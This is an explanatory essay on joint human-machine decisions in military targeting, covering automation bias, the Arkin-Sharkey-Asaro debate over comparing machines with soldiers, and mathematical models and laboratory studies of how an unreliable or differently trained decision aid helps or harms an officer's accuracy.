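# Human-machine decisions in war when the AI is weak or trained differently from its users

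## The claim that machines decide better than soldiers, and the objection to it

Armed forces use software to help people choose targets, defend against attack and plan operations. A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends an identification, a target or a plan, which a person can accept or reject. The plan is often a course of action, meaning a candidate plan for a military task that states which forces do what, when and how. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that militaries have had such software for decades, for example to detect objects in the sky or to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Older programs follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input. Newer ones learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and people often cannot reconstruct how the software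 got from input to output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang are also wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps its user.

Suppose a program scans drone pictures and marks a truck beside a barn as a missile launcher. An officer compares the mark with other reports. If nothing contradicts it, the officer may accept it and pass the truck on as a target. If a patrol saw a farmer loading hay there an hour ago, the officer may reject it. Either way, this is a joint decision, meaning that a person makes the final decision after seeing a machine's recommendation.

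A joint decision can go wrong because the person relies on the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it and, for example, targets the hay truck. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses something the machine didn't flag, such as a real launcher in a picture that nobody looks at again. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when its accuracy warrants following it.

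Both definitions depend on reliability, the share of cases in which the machine's output is correct under stated conditions. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, distinguishes a capable system, which can do a task, from a reliable one, which can do it at all times and in varied conditions. Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with how often the machine is right in the situation at hand. If 95 of every 100 marks the truck program makes are correct by day but only 60 are correct at night, an officer with calibrated trust relies on the program in daylight and double-checks it after dark.

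One bad outcome therefore does not prove automation bias or algorithm aversion. An officer who cannot check a daytime mark acts sensibly by accepting it, even in the five cases in which the mark is wrong. To diagnose either one, a researcher has to know how reliable the machine was and what other information the person had.

### Arkin's standard and his critics

The best-known argument comparing machines with soldiers concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. In 2010 the Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, asked whether robots could "conform as well or better than our soldiers" to the laws of war. He did not require perfection, but argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It may also have better sensors and combine more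 information faster, and it has no fear or anger to cloud its judgment. He added that robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the human habit of fitting new information to existing beliefs, and that robots serving alongside soldiers could report violations they observed.

Arkin had survey data on soldiers' conduct but only a research programme for machines. In the survey, conducted in 2006 by the US Army Surgeon General's office among troops in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, and only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Arkin listed the ability to tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining" and wrote that it was too early to know whether the research would succeed. Three years later, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he took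 outperforming humans as the baseline and judged it attainable, "but not soon and not easily". He wanted such machines used only in narrow situations, as adjuncts to soldiers, but held that if they did save civilian lives there might be a moral duty to use them.

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the Sheffield roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) answered that no evidence showed machines could tell civilians from combatants as well as soldiers can. He argued that robots lacked adequate sensing and common sense, and that the laws of war contain no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. His example was the Israeli Harpy, a munition that dives on radar signals and cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on a school roof. Arkin's proposed control software would rely on recognition systems that nobody had yet built.

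Part of this reply is out of date, since machine recognition of objects and faces improved enormously in the following decade. But Sharkey's logical point still holds that a record of soldiers' misconduct does not show that a machine would do better, because it covers only the soldiers. Sharkey would have spent the money on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails and on training them better.

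In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) objected to the form of the argument. He argued that treating the decision to kill as a black box, and calling whichever of the soldier or the machine makes fewer mistakes more ethical, merges an empirical question (can a machine perform acceptably?) with a moral one (should it make the decision at all?). Asaro held that it should not, however well it performs. The later *Crimes of Dispassion* adds that the case for autonomous weapons as a humane alternative too often rests on an idealised account of them.

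But Asaro made a concession that is the most important part of the exchange for decision-support systems. He wrote that if a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any person, armies should use it to advise the person who decides. He added that this person needs time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must answer for the result. A poorly trained person who approves targets from a list on a screen "may be no better than an automaton".

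Few militaries would object to a machine that only advises, but a test of one has to show that it improves what the soldier does. Testing the machine separately on the soldier's task gives evidence about whether it could replace the soldier. Militaries still test planning tools in this older way, as in the US Air Force exercises that compared AI tools with human planners.

### The objection, premise by premise

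The objection to such comparisons leaves Asaro's moral question aside. It runs as follows.

1. A score of machine against human records how often each was right on a particular test, under the conditions of that test.
2. The score supports trusting the machine in war only if the machine is competent at the real task.
3. The score supports ranking the machine above soldiers only if both sides had comparable preparation, including training, information and time.
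4. Where a person makes the final choice, the score supports adopting the machine only if it predicts the joint decision.
5. A score alone does not establish competence at the real task, comparable preparation or the quality of the joint decision.
6. Therefore a score alone does not justify relying on the machine in war.

The conclusion is modest. It leaves open that the machine is excellent, and someone who supplies the missing evidence has answered the objection.

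The premise about competence draws on a distinction in linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity because their clumsy hands hide what they know, yet stare longer at an object that floats without support. To account for this gap when comparing people and machines, Firestone proposes putting human limits on the machine, putting machine limits on the humans, or giving each side a version of the task that suits it. In one study of the second kind, people who had to choose from a machine's fixed list of labels agreed with its seemingly absurd answers more often than chance would predict.

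Firestone worries mostly that a machine can fail a test despite having the ability being tested. The military case also has to consider machines that pass without having the ability, and his examples include this problem too. Many image-recognition networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", because they rely on texture where people rely on shape. Shape and texture usually agree in ordinary photographs, so a test using only such photographs would not expose the difference. Researchers got networks to use shape by retraining them on pictures in which texture was useless. Firestone asks whether machines resemble human minds, which he separates from the engineering question of how to build good machines. An army has no stake in that resemblance, but it needs to know whether a network's test score will hold when the pictures change.

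A test score can also fail to carry over because targets are rarer in the field than in the test. Suppose the truck program detects 95% of launchers and wrongly marks 5% of other trucks. On a test with equal numbers of each, 95% of its marks are correct. In a district where one truck in 100 is a launcher, the same error rates give a very different result. Among 10,000 trucks, the program marks 95 of the 100 launchers and 495 of the 9,900 other trucks, so only 95 of its 590 marks, or 16%, are correct.

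Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, offer a rough guide to where a machine's test scores should hold up in war. Machines have the advantage where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and people have it where data are sparse and judgment is difficult, as in strategy and command. Where goals are clear but data are poor, targeting errors are likely. Intelligence and planning combine plentiful data with difficult judgments, and there Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people and machines to work together. They reason from economics rather than measurement, but they consider that a clever enemy will try to change a problem once a machine becomes good at it, which most tests leave out.

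Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) give the fullest guidance on comparable preparation for people and machines, in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*. They found that published claims of machine superiority often omit how many people took part, how they were recruited or how expert they were. One claim about image classification rested on a single human annotator. They recommend that researchers design the test around the known differences between people and algorithms, give both sides matching trials, and follow good practice in psychology, such as running pilot studies and reporting how much participants varied.

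Cowley and colleagues tested this on 134 people and a standard image-recognition network. Both had to sort computer-generated objects into classes after seeing five examples of some classes and one example of a new class.

| Objects to classify | People, % correct | Network, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Five earlier examples, easy | 94.6 | 92.7 |
| Five earlier examples, hard | 71.9 | 79.6 |
| One earlier example, easy | 95.8 | 54.4 |
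| One earlier example, hard | 70.4 | 36.7 |

If the test had included only hard objects from the better-known classes, the machine would have beaten the humans. The same network fell far behind them when it had only one example of a class. It was a baseline model that handled unequal numbers of examples badly, so a better one might narrow the gap. Comparisons can also be biased against machines. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

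In this experiment, Cowley and colleagues used nonsense objects so that people could not draw on experience the network lacked. That was fair for a study of learning from few examples, but it would be unfair in a test of decisions in the field, where the officer's outside knowledge, such as the patrol's report about the hay, is a large part of the reason for having an officer there.

### Human alone, machine alone, and both together

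A study can report how well people do alone, how well the machine does alone, and how well people do with the machine's advice. Comparisons of machine against human give the first two figures, but the third is the performance a military gets when it buys a decision-support system.

The joint figure is hard to guess from the other two. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment that compared prescribing with and without software that warns of errors. Compared with working unaided, correct advice cut errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. As a rough estimate, such an aid would have to be right about 60% of the time to leave the total number of errors unchanged. This assumes that the unaided error rate is the same in cases where the advice is correct and cases where it is incorrect, and that users keep treating the advice the same way. The second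 assumption is doubtful, because people who get a lot of bad advice may well stop listening.

The control condition makes such figures informative because it shows how people perform without the aid. *Automation* reports an experiment that put people through identical events with and without an automated aid, and found that the errors of omission came from having the aid, not from general complacency. When the aid did not fail, the people who had it did modestly better than those who did not.

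The program's accuracy on its own matters too. Suppose officers identify 80% of trucks correctly, the program 90%, and officers with the program 85%. The program has helped, but the officers would have done better by accepting every mark it made. Many advocates of teamwork hope for complementarity, where person and machine together do better than either alone, and here that would take more than 90%. An army that agrees with Asaro may still prefer 85% with a person who really decides to 90% with a person who merely approves, but it should know that it is giving up five percentage points of accuracy.

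### Four faults behind a bad joint decision

At least four different faults can lead a human and an AI to the same mistaken strike on a hay truck, and each needs a different fix. "The AI failed" and "human error" are therefore both poor descriptions of a joint decision that goes wrong.

| Fault | In the truck example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A weak model | The program confuses launchers with farm trucks even in pictures like those it learned from | A better model, or none |
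| A model trained for other conditions | The program learned from summer desert and now meets snow-covered farmland | New training data, or limits on where units use it |
| An undertrained user | The officer has never practised with the program and does not know how to check a mark | Practice, including on cases where the program fails |
| A user whose expectations do not fit the machine | The officer takes an unmarked picture to mean that no civilians are present, though the program looks only for launchers | A clear account of what the program does, or a different tool |

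Engineers call the snow-covered farmland a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Training mismatch is a broader term for any difference between the machine's training, the user's training and the demands of the task. Such a mismatch can affect even a model that performs well in the conditions it was trained for.

Even experienced operators can have misplaced expectations of a system, though people tend to treat these as part of poor training. Wood imagines two forces using the same lethal drone. A regular army unit at war may find it highly trustworthy, while peacekeepers find it deeply untrustworthy, because killing efficiently does not serve their mission. Wood also notes that a system may reliably locate enemy vehicles and guide weapons to them without taking account of civilians nearby. More practice operating such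 a system would not correct an officer's belief that it takes civilians into account.

The distinctions also limit what an experiment can prove. If researchers give a deliberately faulty aid to students who have never used one, they combine a weak model with undertrained users, and they cannot tell from a bad result which of the two caused it. A better model also would not help the person in Asaro's example who approves a list of targets without the training to question it.

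### Choosing among the options at hand

A commander may reply that the choice in war is between the tired, half-trained analysts on shift and a program trained on millions of pictures, not between an ideally prepared soldier and an ideally tested machine. If the program makes fewer mistakes tonight, the unfairness of the comparison is no reason to ignore the result. Arkin argued similarly that modern war puts soldiers in conditions for which no human being was designed. The law also supports comparing the means a commander actually has. In a 2011 speech that Asaro quotes, Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, recalled that attackers must take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods. If robots or remote-controlled weapons would harm fewer civilians for the same military gain, Kellenberger said, one could argue that a commander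 has to consider using them.

The reply succeeds against the premise about comparable preparation, at least for someone who must decide now. Cowley and colleagues allow that researchers may want to know whether algorithms beat people at exhausting work, in which case resting the participants first would spoil the test. An unequal comparison can be the relevant one if the test reproduces the inequality that exists in the field.

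The reply does not address the other two conditions. A commander who picks the better of two options still needs to know how well the program does on tonight's pictures, and how well it and the tired analysts do together if they are to review its marks. The reply is also weaker for a defence ministry that has two years before it signs a contract, because the ministry can change the options, for instance by training the analysts, which is where Sharkey wanted the money to go. Asaro warned that armies that degrade human decisions to the level of a machine have no excuse for lowering the standard by which they judge those decisions. For the ministry, the relevant comparison is between well-trained analysts without the program and equally well-trained analysts with it.

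## Theory: when an unequal partner helps or harms a joint decision

The truck program will seldom be exactly as good as the army analysts who use it. Two simple models show that the weaker partner, whether program or analyst, can still improve a joint decision. One model covers any choice between two answers, and the other describes pairs of people who judge the same picture. Both also show how an unequal partner can do harm.

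### When the officer and the program disagree

Suppose an officer decides whether each truck is a launcher before seeing the program's answer. If the two agree, the officer has no reason to change anything. If they disagree, one of them must be right, since there are only two answers. An officer who is wrong can then use the advice to correct a mistake, and an officer who is right can be talked out of a good decision. Advice therefore raises accuracy only if

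P(human wrong, machine right) × rate of following correct advice > P(human right, machine wrong) × rate of following wrong advice,

where both rates count only cases of disagreement. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use this model to explain why people get less from AI advice than they could.

We assume for now that errors are independent, so the officer is no more likely to misjudge a truck when the program does. If the officer is right 80% of the time and the program 60%, the program's advice can correct a mistake in at most 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of cases and cause one in at most 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%. The program helps only if, when they disagree, the officer is more than 0.32/0.12 ≈ 2.67 times as likely to follow its advice when it is right as when it is wrong.

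| Program's accuracy | Officer (80%) wrong, program right | Officer right, program wrong | Ratio the officer must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 32% | 2.67 |
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.44 |

With the 60% program, an officer who follows 60% of the correct advice and 10% of the wrong advice reaches 84% accuracy. If the officer instead follows 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy falls to just under 78%, which is worse than having no program. With the 90% program, an officer could follow wrong advice at twice the rate of correct advice and still gain slightly.

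An officer who cannot tell good advice from bad follows both at the same rate, so the pair's accuracy always lies between the officer's and the program's, and complementarity is impossible. Accepting half of the 60% program's objections gives 70%, and accepting half of the 90% program's gives 85%. This leaves the question, raised in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, of why a person should take part at all when the machine is more accurate, law and ethics aside. To beat the 90% program, the officer would have to reject its wrong advice at more than 2.25 times the rate of its correct advice.

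Berger and colleagues distinguish between how well a person can tell correct advice from wrong advice and how readily the person accepts advice in general. Someone working with a weaker machine needs to be sceptical in general but good at spotting the unusual cases in which the machine is right. In the ten civilian datasets they pooled, people followed correct opposing advice about 1.7 times as often as wrong advice, which would not be enough for the 60% program.

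There is no obvious reason to expect anyone to manage better. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen argue in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013), an analysis from the late 1980s, that one should assume people cannot tell good advice from bad unless there is a strong reason to think otherwise. Judging whether a mark is correct is, after all, much the same task as judging the truck. But the officer may have information that provides such a reason, such as the patrol's report about the hay or the knowledge that the program does badly at night.

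People can also do well with an aid if they can tell when they are likely to be wrong, even if they don't know where the aid goes wrong. In one of Lehner and colleagues' examples, the user alone is right 60% of the time and the aid 70%. The user correctly predicts in 70% of cases whether their own answer will be right, and relies on the aid only when they expect to be wrong. Together they are right about 74% of the time.

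An army could also stop asking the officer to judge advice. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and a machine answer separately, and that a second person, also unaided, breaks the tie if they differ. If the errors are independent and both people are equally accurate, this procedure beats one person alone whenever the machine is right more than half the time. With two 80% officers and the 60% program, accuracy rises to 83%. The gain comes from adding the program, since two such officers who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would stay at 80%. The second officer is needed in 44% of cases.

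### Sharing confidence

The disagreement model treats each answer as a yes or no, but people usually also convey how sure they are. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied what pairs of people gain from sharing their confidence. Two participants watched two brief displays of striped patches, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each privately judged whether that patch was in the first or second display. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer, and then both learned which answer was correct.

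Their measure of ability was sensitivity, written *s*. It records how sharply a person's answers switch from one display to the other as the difference in contrast changes. Bahrami and colleagues compared four accounts of what a pair might do:

- If partners toss a coin when they disagree, the pair's sensitivity is at most the average, (s₁ + s₂)/2.
- If they learn who is better and defer to that person, it equals the better partner's.
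- If they share only their confidence, it is (s₁ + s₂)/√2.
- If each conveys both what they saw and how reliable their view is, it is √(s₁² + s₂²).

The last two differ because a person's confidence doesn't show how clear their view was. The follow-up paper, *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012), explains this with two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. An umpire's confidence is the strength of the impression divided by its noise. If the umpires add up their confidence, the signals sum to s₁ + s₂, while the two independent sources of noise, each of size one after that division, combine to √2. Ideal weighting would first multiply each umpire's confidence by that umpire's sensitivity, so that a poor view counted for less. But a listener who hears only "I'm fairly sure" cannot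 tell whether the umpire had a strong impression or a clear view.

Under the confidence-sharing formula, a pair beats its better member only when the weaker partner has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger one's sensitivity. If the partners' sensitivities are 2.0 and 0.6, sharing confidence gives the pair 2.6/√2 = 1.84, which is worse than the stronger partner alone. Ideal weighting gives √4.36 = 2.09, and it can never do worse than the better partner.

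For pictures of a fixed difficulty, sensitivity can be converted to percentage correct. If the stronger partner is right 80% of the time, a partner with 30% of its sensitivity is right about 60% of the time, like the officer and the weaker program. Sharing confidence would make the pair right 78% of the time, and ideal weighting would raise that to 81%. The weaker partner would have to be right about 64% of the time before sharing confidence did better than the stronger partner alone. The partners don't need equal ability, but a much weaker one adds little even when the pair weights its advice ideally. To reach the 84% in the earlier example, the officer would need information beyond the two judgments, such as the patrol's report.

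The experiments supported the confidence-sharing account. Pairs whose members had similar sensitivity did better than the better member alone. Bahrami and colleagues then secretly added visual noise to one partner's display, to both or to neither, at random on each trial. Pairs with equally good or equally bad views still gained from talking, but pairs in which only one partner had a noisy view did not reliably gain. In most cases where the weaker partner had less than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair did worse than the stronger partner alone.

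The follow-up gave the noise to the same partner throughout and told both partners after every trial who had been right, so they could learn whose view was worse. The earlier participants may have had no way to know this. Pairs who talked still did significantly worse than their better member. Pairs who showed their confidence on a five-step scale, without talking, did about as well as the better member. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that people in conversation treat a partner as an equal out of politeness, or that the weaker partner wants to contribute. When both partners had clear views, however, talking alone worked best, and making people use the scale as well reduced the benefit.

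Pairs who could share only their choices, not their confidence, failed to beat their better member even though they received feedback. Pairs who could talk benefited from working together even without feedback. This is encouraging for war, where people may learn the truth about a target late or never, but the benefit depends on people being more confident when they are right. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes experiments by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence when it pointed to the wrong answer, and did worse together than alone.

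The 41% threshold comes from pairs of people comparing faint patterns and may not carry over to an officer with a computer. *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion* extends the benefit to spotting changes in natural scenes, where pairs also became more willing to report a change, but it too studied human pairs. Unlike a human partner, a program can display its confidence next to its record in similar conditions, for example "80% confident; right 60% of the time at night at this level". This could help by giving the officer the information the umpires could not pass on, but the record is useful only while conditions stay similar. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, warn that AI systems may fail silently and with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions.

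### Why different mistakes are useful

Both calculations assumed independent errors, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. If two judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, each can correct the other in 16% of cases. If they err on the same trucks, they never disagree, so neither can correct the other. Overlapping errors do more harm when the program is weak. If the 60% program is right only about trucks that the officer also gets right, its advice can never correct a mistake, but it can still mislead the officer in 20% of cases.

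A training mismatch, cited in the objection as a fault of the machine, can therefore be an advantage. An officer who has learned from patrols and a program that has learned from drone pictures are likely to misidentify different trucks. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this with 4,800 distorted photographs of everyday things such as boats, bears and ovens. They collected about 29,000 classifications from 145 people, along with each person's confidence, and ran the same photographs through five image-recognition networks. They then used a statistical model to estimate the correlation between two judges' scores for the same picture. It was about 0.7 between two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, and only about 0.4 between a person and a network.

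Their formula for combining two judges becomes Bahrami's ideal weighting when the correlation is zero. For a two-way choice and an officer who is right 80% of the time, the formula gives these results.

| Partner for the 80% officer | Correlation | Best combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Second officer, 80% | 0.7 | 82% |
| Program, 80% | 0 | 88% |
| Program, 80% | 0.4 | 84% |
| Program, 75% | 0.4 | 82% |
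| Program, 60% | 0.4 | 80% |

A program somewhat worse than the officer can thus help as much as a second officer, because its mistakes are less like the first officer's. The 60% program adds almost nothing. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the accuracy of people and networks. A network less accurate than a person could add more than a second person would, but only if the gap in accuracy fell within a fairly narrow range. That range would have had limits even if the errors had been uncorrelated. One older network, AlexNet, was sometimes too weak to be worth including.

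Two features of the study limit what it shows about joint decisions. First, Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity as a mixed pair beating both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is a different test from beating each partner alone. Second, a program combined the partners' answers after seeing the correct answers for a set of training pictures. An officer at a screen has to use judgment to combine the machine's answer with their own, usually without knowing how good the machine is.

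Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse decisions by people who don't know exactly how an AI's estimates relate to the truth. Someone who does know can benefit from any new information in the estimates. For someone who knows only that the estimates are at least somewhat related to the truth, the benefit depends on how the AI's errors relate to their own. If the errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the person can follow a cautious rule that improves on ignoring the AI, however weak or strong that relation to the truth is. If the errors tend to go the same way, this guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough, and the person's own judgment noisy enough, to compensate. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of large language models and found positively correlated errors, which is the more difficult case.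 Instructing the models to concentrate on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

People also overestimate how much two matching judgments prove when both rest on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but two independent flags raise it to 83%. The same arithmetic would apply to detecting a rare launcher. But if the officer and the program both react to the same long shape in the same drone picture, the second flag adds little, and an officer who treats it as confirmation is badly overconfident.

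Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, and show that it can make an informative machine harmful. Suppose an analyst estimates a vehicle's position by averaging ten equally good readings. A program averages five readings, and the analyst treats its answer as five new readings. If three of the five were already among the analyst's ten, the combined estimate is still better than the analyst's own, but if four were, the double counting makes it worse than the analyst's own. So a weak program may do harm where a stronger one with the same share of overlapping evidence would help.

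Overlap is also one reason why a machine's own test score does not predict how good the joint decision will be. A new version may score higher only because it has got better at detecting things the user could see anyway. Lehner and colleagues had already doubted the popular idea that decision aids should imitate human experts, since an aid that uses the same reasoning as its user tends to be right in the same cases.

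*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to follow machines whose errors resembled human ones, whether the advice was correct or wrong. Machines that made different errors could have improved human decisions more, but people's accuracy rose more with the humanlike machines. An army that buys a program for its unusual strengths would have to train people to listen to advice that looks odd to them.

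### Dogs and their handlers

Soldiers already work with partners whose abilities differ from their own, such as dogs that can follow scents their handlers can't but cannot read a map. Wood argues that people who work with opaque AI systems should think of themselves as handlers rather than users. Armies trust dogs in combat even though nobody can inspect a dog's reasoning and well-trained dogs sometimes disobey. Wood attributes this trust to familiarity. A pet's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do.

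Handlers acquire this familiarity by working with the dog throughout its training, and Wood wants future handlers of AI to do the same. They should see which data the engineers use and what mistakes the system makes during training. They should also try to trick or break the system to find its limits, and help repair it after a deployment. An army that buys a finished system and gives it to people who had no part in its training is like someone who buys a trained dog and expects it to obey. Training also affects how a partner does a task. A hunting retriever told to fetch runs straight for the object, while a guide dog first makes sure that its owner is safe.

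In the disagreement model, a good handler follows correct advice much more often than wrong advice. This skill can improve the team's decisions even if neither partner becomes more accurate, which explains how a team can work without equal abilities. The officer with the 60% program needs this skill, and an army that spends its whole budget on the machine gives up the chance to develop it.

But Wood lists several weaknesses in the analogy with dogs. A dog's mistake affects one place, whereas networked software can repeat a mistake across many weapons at once. Dogs err through fear or frenzy, usually in response to something specific, while software errs because of programming faults, bad or poisoned training data, or electronic warfare. Handlers would therefore have to learn different warning signs, and a single software mistake may indicate a much larger fault. Dogs can also show sincerity,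 which deepens trust, but a machine that appears sincere may only be programmed to seem so.

Soldiers' attachment to their machines is a further problem, since armies use machines partly so that machines are lost instead of soldiers. Wood repeats a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. One proposed remedy is to let handlers train with the software and load it into a particular vehicle just before deployment, so that if the vehicle is lost, they still have the software they trained with.

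Another difference is that a dog changes little from week to week, while a software update can change where a program fails, and the handler's feel for it may then be out of date. A nervous dog also often shows its nerves, but a program can put the same neat box around a hay truck as around a launcher. The argument rests on experience with animals, with no measurements of people and AI. Experiments are needed to test whether months of practice would give an officer a reliable sense of when the program's box is wrong.

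### Time pressure, missing information and an enemy

The disagreement model leaves out the time it takes to consider advice. Lehner and colleagues work through a case in which an aid is right 70% of the time and its user, working alone, 60%. The user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, regardless of quality. After rejecting one, the user has less time left and solves only 40% of those cases. Together they are right 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55% of the time, which is worse than either alone. If the user accepts 70% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice, the figure rises to 66%, which is better than the user alone but still worse than always accepting the aid's advice.

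The 40% is an assumption, and an aid that shows useful partial analysis might save time instead. Still, the example casts doubt on whether telling a hurried officer to "consider" every recommendation is a safe compromise. Lehner and colleagues conclude that a user who cannot tell when the aid is wrong would do better with a fixed policy of routinely accepting or routinely ignoring its advice. Wood hopes that a handler's gut feeling could be a faster check, but this again depends on long practice with the system.

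Both models also assume the person has already judged the case, so they leave out errors of omission. If the officer looks only at marked pictures, a launcher the program missed never causes a disagreement. The officer could get better at rejecting hay trucks without finding any of the missed launchers.

A joint decision can also lose information that the officer has. Amin and colleagues distinguish evidence an AI can access, such as historical records, from evidence it cannot, such as some on-the-spot observations. A person can contribute most through the second kind, which includes the patrol's report, but only if they keep using it. The calculations also count every mistake equally, although striking a farmer and missing a launcher are very different errors.

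An enemy can change how accurate the program is, and so whether it helps. Suppose the officer is right 80% of the time and, when the two disagree, has learned to follow 80% of the program's correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice. With a program that is right 90% of the time, the joint decision is right 91% of the time, a small case of complementarity. The enemy then finds a camouflage that cuts the program's accuracy to 60% but does not fool the officer. If the officer's habits stay the same, joint accuracy drops to 77%, below the 80% the officer would achieve alone. A good decoy might fool them both, in which case the program would agree with the officer's mistake and no disagreement would warn anyone.

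## Laboratory experiments with unreliable decision aids

In the camouflage example, the program's accuracy fell but the officer went on trusting it. Psychologists have tested whether people behave like this. They give volunteers a task with a known answer, such as spotting a soldier in a photograph, and an automated aid that is wrong in a fixed share of cases. They can change the aid's reliability or the volunteers' preparation while holding everything else constant. Most of the older aids contained no AI and failed according to a preset script, so experiments with them provide useful evidence about people but little about what machines can do now.

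### How weak is too weak?

*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled 35 comparisons from 20 studies between people who used an imperfect aid, such as an alarm, and people who had none. The benefit rose roughly linearly with the aid's reliability. Below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, which suggests that busy people depend more on an aid.

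An aid cannot cause a mistake in someone who ignores it, so the harm at reliabilities below 70% must come largely from people who keep relying on the aid or whom it distracts. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, describe this pattern in earlier research. People do better with an aid more reliable than they are than they would alone, though not as well as if they had always accepted its advice. They depend on the aid less as its reliability falls, but below about 75% they may still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it.

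The 70% figure would make a convenient specification for buying software, but there are good reasons not to use it as one. For a choice between two answers with independent errors, the disagreement model gives a break-even reliability of

h / (h + r(1 − h)),

where h is the person's accuracy alone and r is how many times as often they follow correct advice as wrong advice. Berger and colleagues found a ratio of about 1.7 in civilian data. With that ratio, someone who is right 80% of the time alone breaks even with an aid that is right 70% of the time. Someone who is right 90% of the time needs an 84% aid, and someone who is right 70% of the time needs only a 58% one. An aid that helps recruits can therefore make an army's best analysts worse.

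Monfort (2017) argued in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* that the 70% threshold needed more examination before anyone applied it to finding targets on a battlefield. The threshold combines results from a great variety of studies.

A follow-up experiment showed how much a single reliability figure can leave out. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in computer-generated grassland. Icons floating above the scene marked the tanks, as they might in a soldier's headset. Each participant used six aids, with reliability ranging from 25% to 100%. One group's aids failed only by leaving tanks unmarked, and the other group's only by marking houses as tanks.

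At the 25% setting, the first kind of aid marked nine of 36 tanks and missed the other 27, but every icon was correct. The second kind marked nine tanks and 27 houses, so three in four icons were wrong. Both aids were "25% reliable", but false marks were more harmful than missing ones. Monfort and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an aid that missed as many as 70% of the targets still improved people's search. Such an aid would fail a 70% rule, even though each target it finds leaves the person one fewer to look for.

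The comparison is imperfect because the group with false marks also had fewer real tanks to find. It still matters for the truck program, whose makers can reduce the number of hay trucks it marks by requiring stronger evidence for each mark, though it will then miss more launchers. An army could therefore change whether the program helps its analysts without changing the program's overall accuracy.

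Unreliable marks also hurt performance more when the tanks were far away, which is where a soldier most wants help. The kind of error and the distance strongly affected how well people did, but had less effect on how much they said they trusted the aid or how hard they found the work. Asking soldiers whether a tool helps them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how well they perform with it.

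### Wrong recommendations and wrong information

*Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) used a task closer to the work of a command post. Eighteen people decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. They sometimes worked unaided and sometimes used software that either displayed information relevant to the choice or recommended engagements. The software that made recommendations came in three versions, which differed in how far they narrowed the options. The software was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

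When the software was right, people decided faster than they did unaided. When the 80% reliable software was wrong, all three kinds of recommendation reduced accuracy more than the information display did. With the 60% reliable software, errors hurt performance whether people saw recommendations or the information display.

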